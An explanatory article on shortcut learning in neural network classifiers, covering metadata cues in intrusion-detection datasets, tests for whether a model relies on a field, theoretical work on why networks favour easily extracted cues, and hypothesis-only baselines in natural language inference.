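# Shortcut learning in neural network classifiers: reliance on metadata fields and what feature-ablation tests show

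## What shortcut learning is and what a test can ask about it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model solves its task using a cue that accompanies the right answer in the data its developers collected, but not in the setting where they want to use the model. An intrusion detector, for example, is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, in this case attacks and benign traffic. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that if most of the attacks in the training data came from one part of the network, the detector may learn to recognise a range of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) instead of anything general about attacks. It would score well on the recorded traffic, but it would miss an attack from any other address and raise a false alarm about an innocent machine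 that later joined the suspect range.

Real datasets come close to that hypothetical example. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited a public collection of 3.6 million traffic records from a test network of internet-connected devices. They set aside one kind of attack, in which the intruder relays traffic between victims and so involves many addresses. Of the remaining 680,865 attack records, 99.50% came from a single machine. A classifier that receives the source address could catch nearly all of these attacks by flagging that machine. The address would be a less reliable cue if the machine also sent a lot of harmless traffic, which the 99.50% figure doesn't measure.

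### Cues, fields and core features

The records in that collection are a structured input, made of named fields or columns, unlike an image or a passage of text. Roy and Minu worked with 81 columns. Fifty-five describe how a connection behaved, such as its duration, the sizes of its packets and the gaps between them. Six identify the machines at either end and six are timestamps. These twelve are clear examples of metadata fields, which record how, where or when an example was produced. Ideally, the behavioural columns contain the core feature, the signal the classifier should use. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label (the correct answer attached to each example) in the collected data but not in the setting where the classifier is supposed to work.

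Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from features other than metadata. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped many scattered cases under one name, describes image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them. Metadata can also be encoded in the image itself rather than in a separate field. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines the traces, mostly too faint to see, that a camera model or JPEG compression setting leaves in a photograph's pixels. It attributes vision models' sensitivity to these traces to training collections in which pictures of certain subjects tend to share a camera or compression setting.

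A formal definition is harder to get right than the verbal one. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*, with *y* as the quantity to predict, and require that

$$s \not\perp y \mid c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad s \perp y \mid c \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for statistical independence. Under this definition, a spurious feature adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature gives during training, but adds none afterwards. This fits the address example if behaviour alone leaves some attacks in doubt. It fits less well where the core feature fully determines the answer. No other feature can then add information, so none counts as spurious, even though a network might ignore the core feature and follow another cue that is equally reliable in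 the training data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and proposes a comparative one, in which one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly follows it on examples where the two conflict.

Usage also varies over whether "shortcut" names something in the data or something a model does. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" when an irrelevant feature is correlated with the label, and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on that feature. If "shortcut" instead names the cue, we need a separate term, "reliance", for the degree to which a particular trained model's outputs depend on a feature, because a dataset can contain an obvious shortcut that a given model relies on very little.

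### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to shuffle the collected examples, hold back a portion (often a fifth), train on the rest and score the model on the held-back portion. This detects a model that has memorised its training examples but not one that relies on a shortcut, because both portions come from the same collection and contain the same cue.

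Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, illustrate this with forty imaginary packets in four sessions of ten. The attacker's packets all have one source address and the harmless ones another. A random split, with 80% of the packets for training and 20% for testing, puts both addresses in both sets, so the rule "this address means attack" classifies every packet correctly in training and in testing. Other fields leak information less obviously. A port number stays the same throughout a session and a packet's identification number goes up by one each time, so a test packet is likely to have close neighbours in the training set. Using real recordings of attacks on connected devices, Kostas and his co-authors pooled two sessions of the same attack and tested single identifying fields on random tenths of the pool. Then they trained on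 one session and tested on the other. Most of the fields did better in the pooled test, as one would expect if the random split leaked information between the training and test sets.

The same idea holds well beyond network traffic. Geirhos and his co-authors trained a small neural network (a layered model that learns by adjusting numerical weights) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. On test pictures from the same source all three give the right answers, and more test pictures of that kind would not separate them. The network had learned location, as became clear when the researchers randomised it and accuracy fell to guessing. (Which rule wins depends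 on how well a cue predicts the label, its predictivity, and on how easily a network can extract it, its availability.)

A shortcut in a table of numbers may be much harder to spot than an address. Tanaka and his co-authors trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, given 59 columns of summary statistics about the problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order doesn't affect the right answer, but it does change many of the columns. The model reached an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems, where 1 is perfect prediction, but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model limited to columns that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both.

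A stricter split helps only if the cue differs between the training and test data. Roy and Minu kept each capture file, a continuous recording of traffic, wholly in training or wholly in testing. When they added timestamps to the behavioural columns, a model built from decision trees still reached a macro-F1 score, which weights attacks and benign traffic equally, of 99.28%, against 99.57% under a random split. The score stayed high because the team that built the collection ran each type of attack in its own stretch of days, so a test file from the same days has much the same dates as the training files.

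### Clever Hans

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans toured Germany answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under different conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners who knew the answer tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping when they relaxed.

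Pfungst exposed the cue by removing it under controlled conditions. More performances of the usual kind would have added little, just as a larger random test set adds little. Using a questioner who didn't know the answer was a cleaner test than blocking the horse's view, because it removed the useful signal and left everything else the horse normally saw. Blinkers block more than the cue, and a horse might do badly simply because they upset it. Some critics wanted Pfungst to go further and give Hans a false cue to produce a predictable wrong answer, but he never managed it. Researchers who remove fields from a classifier's input face the same choices, and many of them still use the horse's name. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses "Clever Hans effect" for a model whose performance drops sharply once the misleading cue changes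 or disappears.

### Four questions about a suspect field

Someone who suspects that a metadata field is a shortcut may want to know any of four things, and people often report evidence for one as evidence for another.

1. Does the field carry information about the label?
2. Is it enough to solve the task?
3. Does this trained model use it?
4. Could a new model do without it?

Whether a field carries information is a question about the dataset, and no classifier is necessary to answer it. A common measure is mutual information,

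$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)},$$

which compares how often a field value *x* and a label *y* occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. It is zero when the field says nothing about the label. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, apply an adjusted version to encrypted network traffic, because a field with very many distinct values can look informative by accident. Addresses and port numbers came near the top in all three of the tasks they studied. They treat a high value as a reason to look closer and not as proof that a model uses the field, which is right. But they also argue that any field a model exploits must share some information with the label, and this can fail for fields in combination. If traffic counts as an attack exactly when two yes-or-no fields disagree, and each is a coin toss by itself, then each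 has a mutual information of zero with the label, while the pair determines it completely.

Researchers use a partial-input test to find out whether the suspect fields are enough to predict the label. They train and test a new model on those fields alone. A high score shows that the dataset can be solved without the core feature, but not whether a model given the full input would rely on the fields. A low score does not rule out such reliance, because the fields may still contribute in combination with other inputs.

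Testing whether a trained model uses a metadata field requires keeping the model fixed and changing its input. Test-time removal deletes or blanks the field in the test data and measures how much performance falls. A permutation test shuffles the field's values across examples, which breaks their link with the label but leaves only values that could have appeared in training. A counterfactual edit changes the field in one example, keeps the rest plausible, and compares the model's outputs before and after. These tests give direct evidence about reliance, although blanking a field can also harm performance merely because the input is unusual.

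A retraining test checks whether a new model could do without the field by removing it from both the training and test data and training again. ("Ablation" means removing or neutralising part of the input and measuring the change, so a report of "an ablation" can mean either this test or removal from a fixed model.) When Roy and Minu retrained their detectors without any machine identifiers, the score of their tree-based model went from 88.36% to 88.07%, and that of a small neural network from 88.66% to 88.65%. The original models could still have relied on addresses despite these small drops, because the retrained models had port numbers and protocol fields and may have got the same information from those.

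Roy and Minu believe that the original models memorised the attacker's address, at least for one faint kind of attack in which malware hides its signals among ordinary name lookups. Three of their four models caught 27.78% of these attacks when given all the fields just described, and none when given only the behavioural columns. The inference is plausible, but the models in the second test were newly trained and also lacked the port and protocol fields. Shuffling the address column and running the original models on the result would test the inference more directly.

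Another test is to run the trained model on data from a different hospital, network or app store, where the cue no longer predicts the label. A drop in performance is some evidence that the model relied on the cue, but two sources usually differ in many ways, so the drop alone doesn't show that any one field caused it.

### Why the intended use decides

None of these tests can establish that a cue is a shortcut, because whether it is one depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of photographs of land birds and water birds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if the task is to sort the birds by their own characteristics, but if the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water is the core feature and the bird is the distraction. Similarly, in hospital records, the fact that a doctor ordered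 a test may be fair evidence for one purpose and a shortcut for another.

Saying that a model should use only causes does not help much. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, observe that tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted the tide from the light might work reasonably well and continue to do so. They read 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not generalise to new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it was socially harmful. Defining a shortcut as a cue that fails where the classifier has to work reflects the objection about generalisation. The other objections can apply even to a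 perfectly stable cue, so a test of stability will not settle them.

Specialists in network traffic disagree over whether to remove metadata fields. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues argue that these fields should be removed from intrusion datasets before training, and they single out the destination port as a prime target for shortcut learning. Wang and his co-authors oppose blanket removal. They argue that the server name a device sends when it opens an encrypted connection may be a sound way to identify an app but a fragile way to detect malware, whose operators can change it. Addresses become unreliable on networks that keep reassigning them, but might be useful in a plant where the machines never move. Removal looks like the safer default for a public benchmark, whose users will deploy their detectors on networks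 nobody has yet seen. Wang's position seems better for a detector built for one known site, provided that the developers state the intended use before they look at the scores, as Arp and his co-authors recommend.

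## Why networks prefer cues that are easy to extract

In the star-and-moon task, location and shape predicted the label equally well during training, so reliability cannot explain why the network learned location. Researchers have studied such preferences with artificial data because it lets them control how reliable each cue is and how hard it is to extract.

### An easy cue against a more reliable one

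In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small five-layer networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Sixteen digits carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can compute. The other sixteen carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), which depends on how digits combine, so no single digit is informative on its own. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% (chance) to 100%. They then measured the networks' reliance on each feature using test data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

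The networks could learn the hard feature, since they relied on it when the easy feature's predictivity was close to chance. But they already preferred the easy feature when its predictivity was 0.8 and the hard feature's was 0.9. The networks had only 256 training examples, so this preference may partly reflect how much data they need to learn the hard feature.

Hermann and Lampinen found that networks preferred the features that were easiest to recover before training. They fitted a linear readout to the internal activations of an untrained network, with its random starting weights, and the readout recovered the easy feature better than the harder one. The same pattern held for two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures of coloured and textured shapes. Before training, colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape always went together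 in the training set, the trained networks represented colour much more clearly, and in some layers of AlexNet shape was harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture always went together, the trained networks represented shape more clearly.

Ease did not override everything. When one visual feature predicted the label perfectly and another only partly, training always strengthened the perfect one.

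### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a dataset in which they could change how easily a network extracts a feature without changing how well the feature predicts the label. Each example has a label *y*, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each number comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, so its sign is a guess at the label. A feature's predictivity is the probability that this guess is right, which fixes the distance $\mu$:

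$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big),\qquad \mu_i=\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i-1).$$

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for bell curves. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, which puts its centres at about ±1.28. The shortcut's predictivity never exceeded 0.9 and was usually lower. At 0.85, for instance, its centres are at about ±1.04.

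The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. The researchers multiply each by a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions and add the results:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

The vectors $w_s$ and $w_c$ are the directions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplifications. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut account for more of the variation in the input, as would happen if a cue had a wide numerical range or appeared in many places. Raising it adds no information about the label, because a classifier could undo the change by dividing by the same number. Nesting also changes availability. It passes a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network, which a model must undo to recover the feature.

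To measure reliance, the researchers tested each trained network on 900 probes, a 30-by-30 grid of values of the two features. On half of the grid the features point to opposite labels. With the network's decision $\hat y$ coded as 0 or 1, and *n* the number of probes,

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

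The score is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally.

Some reliance on a shortcut can be sensible, since even the weaker feature may add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, which for this kind of data is a straight-line boundary:

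$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

In the main experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. At that correlation, when the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. A positive bias means that a network relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does.

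The standard network had eight layers of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network favoured the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network favoured it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. In one setting, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, the bias towards the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. When features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one nested behind fewer nonlinear layers.

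The type of unit also mattered. Networks whose units only compute weighted sums came close to the optimal classifier. Replacing those units with ReLU or tanh, two common nonlinear units, produced a clear bias even in a network with a single hidden layer. This makes it hard to avoid shortcuts by choosing a different network, because networks need nonlinear units to learn complicated core features.

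### Larger objects and simpler backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images containing a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour encoded the shortcut, and the square's colour encoded the core feature. When the two were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with its size relative to the square. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even though it was the less reliable cue.

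One experiment with photographs used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell on those where they conflicted. An optimal classifier would have been much less sensitive to how predictive the background was.

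The researchers concluded from this excess that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, that reasoning is nearly circular, because it infers availability from the preference that availability is supposed to explain. Their next experiments provide better evidence. To make the background harder to use, they removed patches of it, took out its colour or fine detail, added noise, or enlarged the bird. Networks then relied more on the bird. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to extract, so that change doesn't isolate the background's contribution. The effect also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when the team retrained only its final layer.

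### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, to explain why nonlinear units produce a bias when linear ones do not. In a very wide network, each weight changes very little during training, and the network behaves much like a simpler method, kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts a new input's label from the labels of the training examples, using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs called the kernel. The kernel can be broken down into patterns, called eigenfunctions, which the method combines to make a prediction. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and training fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

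In this analysis, a linear network has only one pattern, a weighted sum of the two features. Making one feature more available changes the coefficient on that pattern but not its shape, so the network's decisions stay the same. A ReLU network combines two patterns, one of them curved, and changing a feature's availability changes their proportions and therefore the shape of the prediction.

The team defined a network's sensitivity to feature *i*, written $\zeta_i$, by how its prediction changes as that feature's amplification $a_i$ changes. For a linear network the sensitivities to the two features are always equal. For the ReLU network the difference depends on the product of each feature's amplification and its distance between classes. With $m_i$ for that product, $a_i\mu_i$, their result is

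$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=5670\,\frac{m_1^8\,m_2^8}{(m_1^2+m_2^2)^9}\,(m_1^2-m_2^2).$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product. If two features are equally predictive, it is more sensitive to the more amplified one. At the distances for predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the network is, by this formula, more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's.

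That figure shouldn't be read as a threshold for real networks. The first eight derivatives of the prediction's overlap with the original are the same for both features, and only the ninth differs. That difference shows the direction of the bias but not its practical size. The derivation also covers only two-layer networks, assumes they are extremely wide, and replaces the true ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

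The most doubtful assumption is that examples lie very close to their class centres. Features with so little spread would classify almost every example correctly, but in the experiments the classes overlap enough that the features misclassify at least 10% of examples. The theory and the experiments agree on the direction of the bias, but the theory describes slightly different data.

### When linear networks also favour the majority cue

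Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the same assumption, which they call risky because real examples are widely scattered. They analyse linear networks while keeping the spread. Their data form clusters, and most of the examples fall in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, a linear network trained to minimise squared error gives cluster *k* a weight of size

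$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of the data in the cluster, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\sigma_k$ is its spread. If the cluster has no spread, $\pi_k$ cancels and the cluster's size makes no difference. If there is spread, larger clusters get more weight. A linear network can therefore favour a cue simply because most examples contain it.

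The formula of Lim and colleagues is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks are nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier. The formula describes the best-fitting linear function itself, so it explains how reliance can arise without any departure from the optimum. The distinction may matter little to someone deploying an intrusion detector at a new site, because a classifier that is optimal for the collected data can still fail there.

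Lim and colleagues also dispute the competing explanation that shortcuts arise mainly because common training methods tend to maximise the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. They show that a strong penalty on large outputs, meant to control the margin, makes a linear network converge to the boundary it would learn under squared error. That boundary can still follow the shortcut, so margins may contribute but are not the only important cause.

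Their measure of availability can be applied to real datasets. Instead of setting it in advance, they compute it from a particular network:

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

The vector *g* lists the labels a feature would assign to a sample of training examples, *K* is the network's kernel on those examples, and $\lVert K\rVert_F$ measures the kernel's overall size. The score is high when the feature's labels align with the patterns the network learns fastest.

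On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers chose these shortcut labels by inspecting the networks' own test predictions, which weakens the evidence. Even so, the Waterbirds shortcut label matched those predictions only slightly better than the true label did (about 83% versus 82%).

The availability measure also rises when a shortcut becomes more predictive, so it doesn't fully separate availability from predictiveness. It can also miss a shortcut. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a network trained from scratch first classified every picture as a land bird, the majority class. It later followed the background more closely than the true label, although the background had the lower availability score throughout.

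A cue's availability also depends partly on the network and its earlier training. When classifying dogs and cats in a dataset where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour. A ResNet-18 starting from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animal.

### How an early lead can become permanent

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops the kernel-theory assumption that a network's internal features barely change during training. The data are strings of *d* coordinates, each −1 or +1. The label is always the XOR of two coordinates, so this core feature is perfectly predictive. A third coordinate agrees with the label in a proportion 1 − λ of examples, and the remaining coordinates are noise.

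A two-layer ReLU network learns the third coordinate, the shortcut, first because that coordinate correlates with the label by itself, so training strengthens it from the beginning. Neither XOR coordinate correlates with the label alone, so the network gets a useful signal from this core feature only by combining the two. Both features grow at first, but the shortcut has an initial advantage that increases with the square root of *d*. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence using the shortcut alone. Those examples then have little further effect on the weights, leaving too little signal for the core feature to grow.

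By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it conflicts. This happens even with about as much data as a network would need to learn the XOR without the shortcut.

The proof covers the extreme case where the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar rely on simulations and a simplified analysis. With enough conflicting examples, the simulated networks learned the XOR later in training but also kept the shortcut, with some units devoted to each. Good accuracy on conflicting examples therefore doesn't prove that a network has lost the shortcut.

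### Whether more data helps

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) defines a feature's availability by its length. Each feature is a string of binary digits, and its value depends on whether half of those digits contain an odd or even number of ones. This is parity, which extends XOR to more than two digits. The network has to learn which digits make up that half. An 8-digit feature has 70 possibilities and a 16-digit feature has 12,870, so longer features are less available. Predictivity is the proportion of examples in which the parity matches the label.

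Paren compared plain layered networks with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers coped better with features that were often wrong, while plain networks coped better with long features. Length alone evidently doesn't determine how available a feature is to a given type of network. The comparison is loose, though, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and the two types used different learning rates and safeguards against overfitting.

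One possible reason is that networks favor functions whose output seldom changes when a single input digit flips. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers have this preference and that it makes them worse at learning some functions when the input digits themselves contain errors. Parity is the hardest case for such a learner, because flipping any relevant digit reverses the answer.

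Paren also ran a contest between two features. One had 8 digits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other varied from 6 to 12 digits and from chance to perfect prediction. With 80,000 training examples or more, both types of network learned to use the better feature in every combination. The easy feature's victory in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, with its 256 examples, need not carry over to large datasets. (Paren gave the transformers more training steps as the data grew, which probably helped them.)

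More data helped less when several weak cues competed with one perfect cue. Paren combined five short features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with a single feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both types of network struggled to use the perfect feature once it reached 10 digits. When the weak features had only 2 digits each, the networks struggled only once the perfect feature reached 14 digits. This is surprising, because the shortest weak features would be expected to compete most strongly. They may have given the networks less information for memorising individual examples. An unlimited supply of fresh examples improved the plain networks, but the transformers often did worse.

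### What this implies for metadata fields

These findings suggest that a metadata field with few possible values and a fixed position in the input should be highly available. Examples would include a scanner mark that always appears in the same corner of an X-ray, or a packet header field with only a few settings. This is an inference, since none of the experiments varied the number of values or the position of a real metadata column. The network can use the same weights to extract the field from every example without first locating it, and a yes-or-no value requires little or no nonlinear processing. A core feature, such as the timing pattern of a network connection, may require the network to combine many columns.

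In the closest test of a cue in a fixed position, Lim and colleagues trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A small patch in the corner marked 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones. The patch was more available than the true label, and became more so as they enlarged it from one pixel to a 49-pixel square. Because of this high availability, the network learned the patch first, and early in training its predictions matched the patch better than the digits. Later it partly learned the digits' shapes as well, and its predictions no longer matched the patch better.

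Position can also be a shortcut in text. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compared several shortcuts in reading-comprehension tasks where the model must pick its answer out of a passage. The models learned to exploit the answer's position over the other shortcuts. The easier a shortcut was to learn, the fewer counterexamples the training set needed for models to do equally well with and without it. Developers may therefore need relatively few counterexamples to correct reliance on an easy cue, if they can find or make them.

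*Invisible Shortcuts* tests metadata more directly, but through the traces it leaves in pixels rather than as a separate field. The researchers recompressed ImageNet photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They then varied how often a photograph received its class's combination instead of a random one. As the link between settings and class strengthened, a ResNet-50 became more sensitive to the settings. With a strong link, it did worse on the original test photographs and better on test photographs that carried the same link. A weak link caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. A network can therefore pick up a cue that people can hardly see, but how much it relies on that cue still depends on how well the cue predicts the class.

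The work on amplification implies that a numeric field with values in the tens of thousands, next to columns that stay between 0 and 1, is highly amplified merely because of its units. Rescaling every column to a similar range would remove that advantage. It would not help when several columns encode the same fact, such as an address and its subnet, because repetition also amplifies a cue. These implications are untested on real metadata, and they don't apply directly to decision trees, which split one column at a time and are unaffected by its scale.

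Availability is also relative, so if one behavioural column separates attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly, an address is little or no easier to use. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that developers examine an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which features it may use after training. For a table of traffic records, developers would check how well a linear readout recovers each suspect field, and the core feature too if they can label it. To test the inference itself, researchers could hold a field's predictivity constant, vary its scale or number of values, and measure how much the trained networks rely on it.

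## Training a model on the suspect fields alone

In a partial-input test, the researcher trains a new model on the suspect fields alone. This is a direct way to find out how well those fields predict the label, which researchers decide in advance when they build artificial datasets but don't know beforehand in collected data. Kostas and his co-authors did this with single identifying fields from network packets. The test is best known from language research, where the suspect part of the input is one of two sentences, but the procedure would be the same for a metadata field such as a column of addresses.

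### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out four steps: choosing part of the input, cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scoring it on the reduced test set. A model that had learned from complete examples might fail on the reduced ones merely because they are unlike its training data, which is why training from scratch matters.

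Interpreting a partial-input model's score requires comparing it with two others. The first is the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common label. A partial-input model that only matches this rate has learned nothing useful. The second is the score of a similar model trained on the full input, which shows how much the remaining fields add.

If *S* is the chosen set of fields, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from them is

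$$A^*(S)=\sum_s P(s)\,\max_y P(y\mid s).$$

The most accurate classifier that uses only the suspect fields predicts the most common label for each combination of their values *s*. Suppose a hospital took 60% of its X-rays on scanner A, where 90% of patients were ill, and 40% on scanner B, where 20% were ill. A classifier that sees only which scanner was used would be right 86% of the time if it labeled all of A's patients ill and all of B's healthy. Labeling every patient ill would be right 62% of the time, which is the majority-class rate.

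A model trained on the suspect fields alone may fall short of the best accuracy those fields allow, because it had too few examples or was the wrong kind of model, but it can't exceed that limit except by luck in the choice of test examples. Its score is therefore a lower bound on how well the fields predict the label. A high score is good evidence that they predict it, whatever model produced the score, but a low score may be due to the model. A low score also doesn't rule out cues in the omitted fields or in their combinations with the suspect fields.

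### Sentences without their premises

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. If the premise is that two women are hiking in the wilderness, it follows that two women are outdoors (entailment). It can't be true that they are in a living room (contradiction), and they may or may not be sisters (neutral). The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a model that receives only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label.

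In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues checked this on ten datasets by training a neural network on the hypotheses alone. The table lists the datasets from smallest to largest, with accuracy in per cent. The MNLI figures come from its development set and the others from test sets.

| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority class | Best published result at the time |
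|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 3,400 | 49.95 | 49.95 | 49.5 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.27 | 85.27 | 92.2 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 84.6 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.40 | 42.40 | 56.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 66.56 | 60.04 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 62.61 | 57.26 | none given |
| SPR | 150,000 | 86.57 | 65.44 | 80.6 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 61.11 | 57.48 | 80.5 |
| MNLI | 425,000 | 55.52 | 35.45 | 80.6 |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 69.00 | 34.28 | 89.3 |

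The largest gain was on SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, where the hypothesis-only model was right twice as often as the majority-class rate. The cause lies in how the Stanford team collected the data. They showed paid workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three more captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The workers fell into habits, which show up in the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

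$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined part of SNLI and found that 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were labeled contradiction, as were 84% of those containing "sleeping". The captions mostly describe people doing things, so saying that the people are asleep is an easy way to contradict a caption. "Vacation" and "birthday" were associated with the neutral label, presumably because workers invented plausible details that the caption didn't mention.

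A model can score highly without relying on quirks of this sort. On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result. That dataset's hypotheses come from templates and include "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which most people would accept without reading the premise. Poliak and his co-authors allow that guessing from knowledge of the world may be a fair part of understanding language, unlike guessing from the habits of paid workers. Readers can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of guessing a model relied on.

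The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, and on each of them the model gave every example the majority label. Too little training data or an absence of cues would explain this equally well. In DPR, for example, the hypotheses repeat the premise with a pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", so a person could usually judge them without the premise, but the network failed to learn to do so.

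Stronger models have barely raised the accuracy achieved from hypotheses alone on SNLI. Using BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, Feng and his co-authors got 70.1% from hypotheses alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, got 70% from hypotheses and 91% from both sentences with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. Proebsting and Poliak got 72% from hypotheses with BERT. The best possible accuracy from hypotheses alone is probably not far above 72%.

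Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives a more recent and lower figure for a small hypothesis-only model, but it is less reliable because the text puts the accuracy at 57.7% and the results table at 45.8%. Accuracy with both sentences is 89.3%. The lower figures don't show that SNLI has fewer artifacts than earlier results suggested. The dataset is the same, and each model's accuracy is only a lower bound on how well the hypothesis alone can predict the label, so the highest result is the one to use.

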